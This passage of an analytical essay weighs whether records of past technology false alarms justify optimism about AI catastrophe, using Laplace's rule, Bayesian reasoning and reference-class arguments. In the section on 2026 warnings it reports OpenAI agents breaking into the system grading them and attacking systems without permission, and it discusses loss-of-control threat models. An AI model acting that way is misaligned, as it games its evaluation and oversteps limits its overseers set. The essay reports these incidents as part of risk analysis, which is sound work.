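The scientists then tested whether their fear was justified. The laboratory strain of bacteria survived poorly in the human gut. A team at the US National Institutes of Health fed mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become infected. The institutes began relaxing their rules in 1978. The public had become alarmed later than the scientists. In 1976, for example, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months.

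Mirror life is at an earlier stage. Natural proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. Some of these scientists had hoped to make mirror cells. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Hardly anyone outside biology had heard of the idea. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so, like grey goo, it has no exposure record. Its mechanism is less speculative than grey goo's, though, because ordinary bacteria already grow and spread and chemists have made some mirror-image proteins.

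Specialists who raise an alarm first take the hazard seriously, but they may still be wrong. They were right about the bomb and mostly wrong about recombinant DNA. A short record of exposure to a technology tells us little about whether the alarm is justified. The best way to sort these cases is by whether new evidence makes specialists more or less worried, but this only works once there is some evidence, and little has come in so far on mirror life.

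### Reasons to put AI with the feared technologies

Risk researchers look at how dreaded a hazard is and how unfamiliar it is, and AI rates high on both. An uncontrollable machine that could kill everyone is about as dreaded as a hazard can be, and a machine cleverer than any human is new and poorly understood. In a 2026 survey by Chapman University, Americans were more afraid of AI harming politics or the economy than of climate change, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). People who used AI a lot worried less, perhaps because familiarity reassured them or because people who already liked the technology used it more.

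The fear is also much older than the technology. In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, David Moschella traces it from Frankenstein's monster to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He wrote the piece in 2023 for ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation. By then, Hinton and other leading researchers had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Moschella listened to the signatories' interviews and heard only familiar worries, such as fake videos and students cheating on essays. He dismissed the idea of AI turning against humans as science fiction.

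James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, goes further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calling fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong, including those over mass famine, overpopulation and peak oil. He accepts only nuclear weapons as a real threat to human existence, and thinks decades of films about them taught people to expect catastrophe from science.

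Lewis's list is weaker than it looks. One of his failed predictions is that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which he contrasts with 7 million deaths from COVID-19. The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was much closer than he allows. Some of the other alarms came from scientists, such as Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*. Those cases show that experts can raise false alarms, but not that experts stayed calm while the public panicked.

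Several sceptics know the technology far better than Lewis or Moschella. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research that today's AI is built on. He argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence, and he has long rejected the idea that AI will take over. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions are slow to adopt even highly capable inventions. They regard catastrophic loss of control as a speculative risk, meaning nobody yet knows whether it is greater than zero.

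The feared disaster depends on a long chain of events. AI would have to take over most AI research. The resulting systems would have to improve their successors faster than the problems got harder. People would then have to lose control of them, and the systems would have to do something terrible. Observers disagree even about the first step. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some see AI's use in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

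In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the doubters some mathematical support by showing that truly runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. An important variable is how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose the first round takes six months and every later round takes half as long as the one before. The total is then 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, so infinitely many rounds would fit into a year. If no round can take less than a month, at most twelve would fit.

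Ord's result doesn't put a safe limit on the worst case. He also identifies kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never become infinite, and AI would not need infinite ability to escape human control. Freitas could calculate the heat that grey goo would give off, but nobody has a comparable calculation of how capable a machine would have to be before people could no longer stop it.

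### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI systems that do AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines and a co-founder of Anthropic.

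The statement's signatories request the option to slow down, not a slowdown itself, and Fortune (2026) described the language as careful and slightly vague. People could sign it for quite different reasons. Shengjia Zhao commented that the labs were very close to AI that could outperform the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger's comment began with a condition, "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity".

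In September, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) published a longer argument, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI. Companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, so a system that could do this work might add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those systems would help build better ones, and years of progress might take months or less. Hinton and Bengio are among the authors, along with senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). LeCun did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

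According to *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), Chan and colleagues call this far from certain, because shortages of computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. Their most striking evidence is a figure from Anthropic that outsiders can't easily check. The company reported that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

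Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now favors slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development, and because in the summer of 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

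During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents tried to break into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

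The incidents show that AI agents can do harmful things without anyone's permission, but not that people would be unable to stop a more capable system. Before 2023 that worry rested almost entirely on argument, whereas researchers can now observe some of the behaviour the argument predicted.

Some specialists have become more worried as a result. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and thought people could make it safe, though in 2023 he already put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in five. In September 2026 he said there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making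 AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

AI has therefore moved closer to climate change on the feature that best sorts the past cases, but the evidence is much thinner. Climate scientists' confidence grew over decades, as many independent groups measured the temperature of the air, oceans and ice. The warnings about AI came within a few months of each other, and the people behind them overlap heavily. Pachocki and Dawn Song, for example, both signed the July statement and co-wrote the September paper. Much of the evidence comes from inside the AI companies, and experts such as LeCun have seen no reason to change their minds.

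### Do the laboratories gain from sounding powerful?

Industries usually try to calm the public, as the nuclear and GM leaders who called Fischhoff's group hoped to do. A reactor company gains nothing by saying that its reactor might explode, but an AI company that warns its product may soon be smarter than its creators is also advertising how capable the product is.

The boast could be worth a lot of money. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Anthropic had taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and xAI, whose owner Elon Musk supported him, had recently raised $20 billion. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers thought Amodei's essay was a marketing ploy. Alberto also thinks two American companies dominate the most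 advanced AI. Limits on the pace of development could protect companies already ahead.

But this explanation doesn't fit everyone who has given a warning. Hinton has left Google, Bengio is a university professor, and Andrew Barto, another author of the September paper, is a retired professor. It also doesn't fit everything the companies have done. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, although both were also reportedly working on more powerful models. Pausing is expensive, and admitting that your product attacked someone is unlikely to attract customers. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to the language models he criticises.

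People should discount evidence more when it is easier to hype. A company that reports how much of its research AI can do is measuring its own success, so people should treat that number with caution. An attack on an outside organisation is harder to exaggerate because the victim and independent investigators can examine it.

### Several hazards under one name

"AI risk" covers lost jobs, faked videos, engineered pandemics and machines that escape human control, which have little in common except the technology. Moschella lists a dozen such fears and argues that AI becomes less frightening when people deal with each one separately. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* also separates the dangers, and so does *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which treats an AI takeover as only one of many challenges that very rapid progress would bring. None of the past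 cases matches any of these hazards exactly, but some come closer than others:

| Hazard from AI | Evidence so far | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Researchers can measure employment now | Earlier waves of automation |
| False information and biased decisions | Users already encounter both | Climate change, in being gradual and diffuse |
| A pandemic that someone uses AI to create | No known case | Nuclear weapons, as a deliberate use of science |
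| Loss of control over AI systems | Unauthorised actions, so far with little damage | Recombinant DNA in 1975, before the experiments |
| One company or state gaining decisive power | No case yet | The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 |

The division matters because a false alarm about one hazard is little evidence about another. Lewis's main example of exaggerated fear is unemployment. He observes that people have worried about machines taking their jobs since the early nineteenth century, and that new jobs appeared each time. That is a reasonable argument about jobs, but it has almost no bearing on whether people will keep control of AI, because earlier machines such as looms and tractors could not resist being switched off.

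Malo Bourgon, whose organisation warns of AI takeover, agreed in testimony to Canadian MPs (openparliament.ca) that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, but said the danger from nuclear weapons was real. He thinks AI is different in kind from earlier inventions because it could automate automation itself.

Moschella thinks climate change is a better analogy for AI than pandemics or nuclear war. Like fossil fuels, AI is useful and widespread, and he expects its harms to build up gradually, which would leave time to respond. His comparison fits misinformation and bias fairly well, but it would fail for loss of control if Chan and colleagues are right that years of AI progress could happen in months. The comparison is also not very reassuring, since global emissions kept rising through decades of warnings and summits.

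Assessing each hazard separately could understate the risk, because the most serious ones could arrive together and be unmanageable even if each would be manageable alone. If AI greatly accelerated its own development at one company, then within a short time people might lose the ability to supervise it, the company might gain enormous power, and dangerous biological knowledge might spread.

The argument from past technologies most needs to answer the fear of losing control of AI. Among these cases, the closest match I can find for that fear is recombinant DNA before the experiments, but it matches only in that specialists raised the alarm early and research could still change their minds.

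Berg's colleagues could test the danger they feared on mice in a sealed laboratory without causing an epidemic. AI researchers can also test present systems, but they can't learn what a stronger system would do by testing one too weak to escape control. The mice stayed healthy, but in early AI tests some agents attacked systems they had no permission to access.

The outcome of AI development also depends on what people do next. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that careful training, testing and laws can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. He has an interest in saying so, since he opposes stopping development altogether. This dependence on human choices does not set AI apart from climate change, since the warming in 2100 also depends largely on how much carbon dioxide people emit before then.

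## How much does a record of false alarms lower the odds of an AI catastrophe?

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent should lower it to about 7 percent on learning that four other feared technologies caused no catastrophe. People who expect AI to be safe because earlier alarms were false usually put the chance much lower, and most of the difference comes from an assumption about experts.

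### The argument step by step

Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, gave a short version of the argument at a New York Times conference. Everything from trains to electricity, she said, "was considered the end of the world at some point". A fuller version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The public feared nuclear power, GM food, self-replicating nanomachines and mobile phones more than experts did.
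2. None of those technologies caused a catastrophe.
3. The public now fears advanced AI more than experts do.
4. So advanced AI will probably not cause a catastrophe.

The weak form of the argument is only that the public's fear of AI is little evidence that AI is dangerous, while the strong form is that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

It is plausible that public fear is poor evidence of danger. Many people feared GM food and phones, which seem to be safe, and many worried less than scientists did about climate change. But poor evidence of danger isn't evidence of safety. A smoke alarm that goes off at random can be ignored, but it gives no reason to think the house isn't on fire.

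Suppose that 10 percent of new technologies are dangerous. If the public fears half of the dangerous ones and half of the safe ones, a feared technology still has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it fears 60 percent of the dangerous ones and 30 percent of the safe ones, the chance rises to 18 percent. Fear would lower the chance only if people feared safe technologies more often than dangerous ones. Four safe technologies aren't evidence of that, because they provide no information about how often the public fears dangerous ones.

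The second premise is true but proves less than it seems to, if a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Hardly anyone thought that phones or GM food would kill that many people. Some opponents of nuclear power expected millions of deaths, but even four million would have been only about 0.1 percent of the world's population in 1980. Only grey goo was feared as a catastrophe that large, and nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines it would require. Even people who feared the other three technologies would therefore have expected them to cause no catastrophe on this scale.

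The third premise is true of jobs and daily life, but experts rated a deadly or very expensive AI disaster by 2050 as more likely than the public did.

### Laplace's rule

A driver who has made four trips without an accident can't conclude that the chance of an accident is zero. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what someone in that position could conclude. If something has happened in *s* of *n* past cases, his rule of succession puts the chance that it will happen in the next case at:

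(s + 1) / (n + 2)

When it has never happened, this is 1/(n + 2).

One way to see why is to give every technology a random number between 0 and 1. A technology causes a catastrophe if its number is below a hidden threshold, which is also a random number between 0 and 1. If the first four technologies are all safe, the threshold must be lower than their four numbers, making it the lowest of five. The next technology causes a catastrophe only if its number is lower still, which would make it the lowest of six. The chance of that is one in six, or about 17 percent.

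| Feared technologies with no catastrophe | Chance for the next one, by Laplace's rule | Chance for the next one, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 17% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Laplace's rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, every possible chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This is equivalent to starting at 50 percent, which is far too high a starting chance that, for example, a new kind of phone will kill a tenth of humanity. The last column starts at 10 percent instead, as if someone had already seen ten cases, one of them a catastrophe, which makes the formula 1/(n + 10). The starting assumption matters more than the record when there are only four cases, but hardly matters once there are a hundred.

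So 17 percent shouldn't be treated as an estimate of the danger from AI. It is higher than the 10 percent chance that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave for a catastrophe by 2100, even if AI progress is rapid. But it shows how little four cases can prove. Under Laplace's rule, the chance falls to one in a thousand only after 998 technologies without a catastrophe.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and equally likely to end in catastrophe. Counting 2G, 3G, 4G and 5G phones as four technologies would lengthen the list but add little evidence, because much the same physics makes all of them unlikely to cause cancer. Counting every AI model released without a disaster has the same problem, and weak models are a poor guide to stronger ones.

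Survey statisticians have a formula for samples in which people resemble each other, such as members of the same household. If *r* is the correlation between cases, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for exact repeats, then *n* cases are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation were 0.3, an invented figure, 20 technologies would provide about as much evidence as 3 independent ones, and 100 would provide only slightly more. Laplace's rule would then give a probability of about 20 percent for either list, instead of 4.5 percent for the list of 20 and 1 percent for the list of 100. The formula is only a rough guide here, but it shows why more similar cases soon add little evidence.

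### How much of the reassurance comes from experts

Most people who find the four cases reassuring are relying on their memory that the experts were calm as well as on the number of cases. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much difference the experts' calm makes.

The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 new technologies, 100 of them dangerous. In it, experts are calm about 10 percent of the dangerous technologies and 90 percent of the safe ones, and divided over 20 percent of the dangerous ones and 8 percent of the safe ones.

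| What experts think | Dangerous technologies | Safe technologies | Chance that the technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly calm | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Divided | 20 | 72 | 22% |
| Mostly alarmed | 70 | 18 | 80% |

Experts are calm about 820 of these technologies, and 10 of those are dangerous, so expert calm lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Four safe cases can justify lowering it only to 7 percent. If experts are divided, the chance rises to about 22 percent, because in this example they are two and a half times as likely to disagree about a dangerous technology as about a safe one.

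People had good reason to be confident in advance that phones would not cause a wave of cancer, mainly because physicists did not expect one. That confidence doesn't carry over to AI, because experts disagree about it. The earlier cases can't show that the calm experts are right about AI, so the optimistic argument needs a separate reason to think they are.

The exact results depend on the invented numbers. If experts would be calm about half of all dangerous technologies, perhaps because nobody has yet been able to learn from the harm, their calm would lower the chance of catastrophe only to about 6 percent. Disagreement among experts can also be weak evidence of danger. If AI safety research attracts people who were already worried, experts might be divided over AI even if it were perfectly safe, and the 22 percent would be too high.

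### Where lists of false alarms come from

The four usual cases are famous partly because they ended fairly well. Lists of technologies that alarmed the public rarely include asbestos or leaded petrol, which did serious harm, so these lists can't show how often alarms are false.

The American Council on Science and Health openly chose its cases this way in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). It set out to describe scares it considered unfounded, so every case on its list was a false alarm, at least in its own opinion.

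Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, avoided some of this bias in *True Warnings and False Alarms* by using a list that Edward Lawless had compiled decades earlier. Lawless's list, published in 1977, covered public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. Mazur took 31 of them and used later research to judge whether each warning had been right. He found that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

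That is a much worse record for people who stayed calm than zero out of four. But Mazur counted a warning as valid if it identified a real threat to health, so his figure doesn't measure how often catastrophes happen. He also had to judge disputes that some scientists still considered open.

Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. The amount of media hype made no difference to how often warnings were true. This supports the weak form of the optimistic argument, because campaigners' alarm was worse evidence than scientists' alarm. It is less reassuring about AI, where many of the people raising the alarm are scientists. But much of their alarm has reached the public through open letters and essays, and Mazur's finding was about reports of research.

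### The search for confirmed false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collected cases that someone had already called false alarms and checked whether the label was right. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, lists all 88 cases and the verdict on each.

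A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones, GM organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, damage to the ozone layer |
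| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin, the 1976 swine flu |

Many of the 88 came from the American Council on Science and Health's list. Hansen and Tickner judged several of the council's "unfounded" scares, including asbestos in schools, to be real risks, so people who compile lists of false alarms evidently include some warnings that were correct.

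However, four out of 88 is not the share of alarms that are false. Large studies have refuted the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but Hansen and Tickner left it out only because no government restricted the vaccine. They listed mobile phones as an open question because few studies then covered people who had used phones for more than ten years. The large cohort studies published since would probably move the fear of a wave of brain cancer into the bottom row. They excluded nuclear power because critics of the regulation had considered accidents and radiation leaks but not waste or cost. Waste and cost may be good reasons to regulate reactors, but they don't tell us whether the public was right about accidents.

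The review's "real risk" category is also very broad, covering both global warming and the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate. Acid rain qualified because it had harmed some highly sensitive forests, mainly high-elevation spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although a government research programme found no known damage to most forests. A warning can therefore count as real even if the harm was much smaller than people feared.

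Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, made a more serious criticism in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He accepted that counting false alarms was an excellent idea but argued that the criteria labelled uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Regulators often assume the worst about a chemical to be on the safe side, for example, and the reviewers had treated such assumptions as measurements and disputed statistical associations as proof of causation. Criteria like these could classify a nonexistent risk as real, so Cox thought they might explain why the reviewers found so few false alarms.

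Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they still conclude that false positives are rare compared with real hazards that regulators ignored. Their count can't establish that, because they searched only for alleged false positives and didn't count ignored hazards in the same way. A list like theirs also can't easily separate a danger that never existed from one that precautions averted.

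The four confirmed cases don't help the optimistic argument much either, because experts or officials raised most of those alarms. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. President Ford consulted the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. Regulators required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because of experiments on rats. The US Department of Agriculture wrongly expected a crop disease to destroy much of the 1971 maize harvest.

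Only the fourth case, the use of radiation to kill bacteria in food, resembles the usual examples. Consumers were reluctant to buy irradiated food long after the World Health Organization and other bodies had declared it safe. The other three cases show that alarmed experts can be wrong, which gives some support to people who doubt the warnings about AI.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

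No list of past technologies could include one that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic shadow* (2010) that the historical record therefore systematically understates how often such disasters happen. They were writing about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but the same reasoning would apply to inventions. If half of all civilisations destroyed themselves with their first dangerous machine, every surviving civilisation's history would still contain no such disaster.

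The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that our survival is still evidence that extinction-level disasters are rare, even though nobody could observe their own extinction. If each of ten inventions had an even chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be about one in a thousand. So our survival counts heavily against the idea that the inventions were that dangerous.

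Thomas gives the example of David, who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. If David seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat this diet, he learns little from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, because he could have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. But if he randomly picks ten young people who eat it and they all live to 100, he has good evidence for the diet. People who worry about survivorship treat humanity like the 100-year-olds. Thomas thinks we are in much the same position as someone who flips a coin many times and estimates its bias from the results.

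This dispute is partly about whether people can treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled. It matters little for the usual cases, because survivorship bias could hide only extinction or something very close to it. Reactor accidents, poisonous food and brain cancer would have left plenty of people to count the victims, and so would a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity.

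### Coffee and base rates

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often blogs about AI risk, objected in 2024 to arguments from past panics in general. His example was someone who pointed out that people once feared coffee, which turned out to be fine. Alexander compared this to reasoning that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

He looked for a better argument behind the coffee example. It may show that worried people can be wrong, but that refutes only someone who is completely certain of disaster, and few people are. It may also be meant as a reminder of many other false alarms, but we could equally recall tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming, which people worried about too little. Anyone who appeals to the false alarms has to show that they are more common than the neglected dangers.

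Each example might be a small piece of evidence, and enough of them might add up, but Alexander argued that an example is worth almost nothing if the person offering it went looking for reassuring ones, since there is always at least one to find. He admitted that people on his own side do something similar when they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of nuclear energy less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is hardly evidence that superintelligent AI is possible.

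Alexander's objection works very well against a single example like coffee, but less well against a long and fair list. In the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Collins and Collins reply by comparing accurate and inaccurate predictions of doom, and argue that fears about AI may be misplaced. The comparison Alexander asked for is the right kind of evidence, but its value depends on how the predictions were chosen.

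Even when the list is imperfect, base rates are a useful check on a persuasive argument, especially when there is no better evidence. People can invent a plausible story for almost any disaster, and someone who finds a story convincing can't easily tell whether it is one of the rare true ones, so it helps to ask how often similar stories came true. Joy had detailed reasons to expect assemblers within 20 years, and they did not arrive.

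The weight the base rate deserves depends on what else we know. Laplace applied his rule to whether the sun would rise tomorrow, but added that someone who understood the motions of the Earth and the sun should be far more confident than the rule suggests. Specific knowledge can also make us less confident. For AI, we have arguments about how people could lose control, forecasts from specialists, and recent cases of AI agents attacking systems without permission. Each of these is open to dispute, and a record of three thousand similar cases would be harder to set aside, but three tested technologies are too few to outweigh them.

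A fairer list would consist of warnings recorded before anyone knew how they turned out. It would also include who gave each warning, how much harm they predicted and whether the people building the technology agreed. Mazur's 31 cases come closest, but they stop in 1971 and few involved anything like a global catastrophe.

### Which list does AI belong on?

Even a perfect list would not settle the odds, because AI belongs to many reference classes and the estimate varies greatly between them. The last column shows the estimate from Laplace's rule for each class.

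| Reference class | Outcome | Record | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, GM food and phones | Catastrophe | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| All inventions, assuming there have been 1,000 | Catastrophe | 0 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Mazur's warnings from 1948 to 1971 | Real threat to health | 18 of 31 | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and climate change | Serious harm | 2 of 3 | 60% |

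The bottom two rows count much milder outcomes than a catastrophe, so 58 and 60 percent are not estimates of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. The top two rows cover the same outcome, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 200. The class of all inventions has the advantage of being much larger, but most inventions, such as zips and bicycles, could never have killed so many people.

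Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and no formula solves it. As with the commuter's train in the snow, someone has to decide which features matter. Narayanan and Kapoor group AI with ordinary technologies such as electricity, while Bourgon thinks it is different in kind. Others compare AI to the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for less capable ones. Each side can produce a base rate, but it depends on a judgment about AI that the other side rejects.

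Someone who is unsure can give each answer some weight. Suppose Maria is 90 percent confident that AI is an ordinary technology with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. She thinks that if she is wrong about this, the chance is 20 percent. Her overall estimate is then:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.1%

Almost all of her 2.1 percent estimate comes from the possibility that AI is not an ordinary technology. To get the estimate below 0.5 percent, she would have to be about 98 percent confident that AI is ordinary. Finding 10,000 safe inventions instead of 1,000 would lower it only to 2.0 percent.

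## Did caution produce the good safety record, and what did it cost?

If governments regulated a technology that people feared and it then harmed almost nobody, it may have been safe all along, or the regulation may have made it safe. A clean record hardly helps to tell which. Suppose one technology has a 20 percent chance of a serious accident per decade without rules and a 2 percent chance with them, while another could never cause one. Over a decade under the rules, the first has a 98 percent chance of a clean record and the second has a 100 percent chance.

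If precautions helped make reactors and GM crops safe, their safety record is a reason to take precautions with AI too.

### What changed after Three Mile Island

When the main water pumps failed at Three Mile Island, the reactor shut itself down as it should have. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, while control room instruments showed it as closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the core. The operators thought part of the system was about to overfill, so they cut back the emergency water, and the core overheated.

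The regulator's reforms dealt with most of these failures. Plants had to improve their relief valves, instruments and operator training, and report serious events immediately. At least two government inspectors now work full time at every American plant. Within nine months of the accident, the industry also formed its own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

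American reactors had far fewer problems in the decades after the Three Mile Island accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that events with serious safety implications fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from over 500 a year to about 50, and workers' total radiation dose fell by more than 80 percent.

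The reforms probably deserve some of the credit, but these figures can't show how much. They begin six years after the accident, and the regulator was judging its own work. An idle reactor also loses money, so companies had a reason to prevent shutdowns whatever the rules required. Core melts are too rare to show how much the reforms helped. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without one, but even at the worldwide rate of one per 3,700 reactor-years, there would be about a 30 percent chance of having none.

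Chernobyl shows more clearly what precautions can do. In American reactors, the chain reaction depends on the cooling water to slow the neutrons, so it dies down if the water boils away. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons, and its water mostly absorbed them, so boiling sped up the reaction. Its control rods had graphite tips, which briefly sped up the reaction further when the operators inserted the rods to stop it. The reactor also had no full containment building, the thick shell that held in most of the radioactive material at Three Mile Island.

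The explosion at Chernobyl might have broken through a containment building, but the two accidents still make it hard to argue that reactors are safe however people build them. American regulators and engineers had adopted containment buildings by the early 1960s, before most of the public feared reactors, so cautious experts deserve more credit for them than protesters do.

### The soybean that nobody sold

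Developers created the Brazil nut soybean, which they later abandoned, to make poultry feed with more methionine, a nutrient that ordinary soybeans contain little of. Nordlee and colleagues (1996), in *Identification of a Brazil-nut allergen in transgenic soybeans*, tested whether the added gene made the soybeans a risk for people with Brazil nut allergies.

Researchers tested the blood of nine people with the allergy, and antibodies from eight of them attached to the new protein. They also pricked the skin of three people with extracts of modified and ordinary soybeans, and all three reacted only to the modified ones.

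This is about the best evidence we could have that testing prevented harm, because the researchers identified the danger itself. But the case was easy because they already knew that Brazil nuts cause allergies and could find allergic patients to test. When a protein comes from a bacterium that nobody has eaten, there are no such patients, so researchers have to rely on weaker clues, as they did with StarLink maize.

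The main precaution for phones was a limit on exposure, set to prevent heating rather than the cancer people feared. Absorbing about 4 watts per kilogram across the whole body starts to warm it noticeably, and the committee behind many countries' rules divided that by 50 to get the 0.08 watts per kilogram that Australia allows for the public. If radio waves caused cancer in some way other than heating, this limit might not have prevented it. Regulation therefore probably explains little of why brain cancer didn't surge, which makes phones the clearest false alarm of the three tested cases.

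### Lives saved by reactors

Caution can also kill people, most obviously when it keeps coal plants running. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated how many lives reactors had saved by replacing fossil fuels in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*. They multiplied the electricity that reactors generated from 1971 to 2009 by the number of deaths that coal or gas causes per unit of electricity. Their central estimate was 1.84 million deaths prevented, against about 4,900 that nuclear power caused, according to Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013). The upper estimate was over 7.5 million, and the death rates were the largest source of uncertainty, according to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*.

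The calculation assumes that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have generated the electricity. That seems reasonable for those decades, since wind and solar power were expensive. But the result depends heavily on which fossil fuel is assumed, because gas kills about a ninth as many people as coal for the same amount of electricity, according to Our World in Data.

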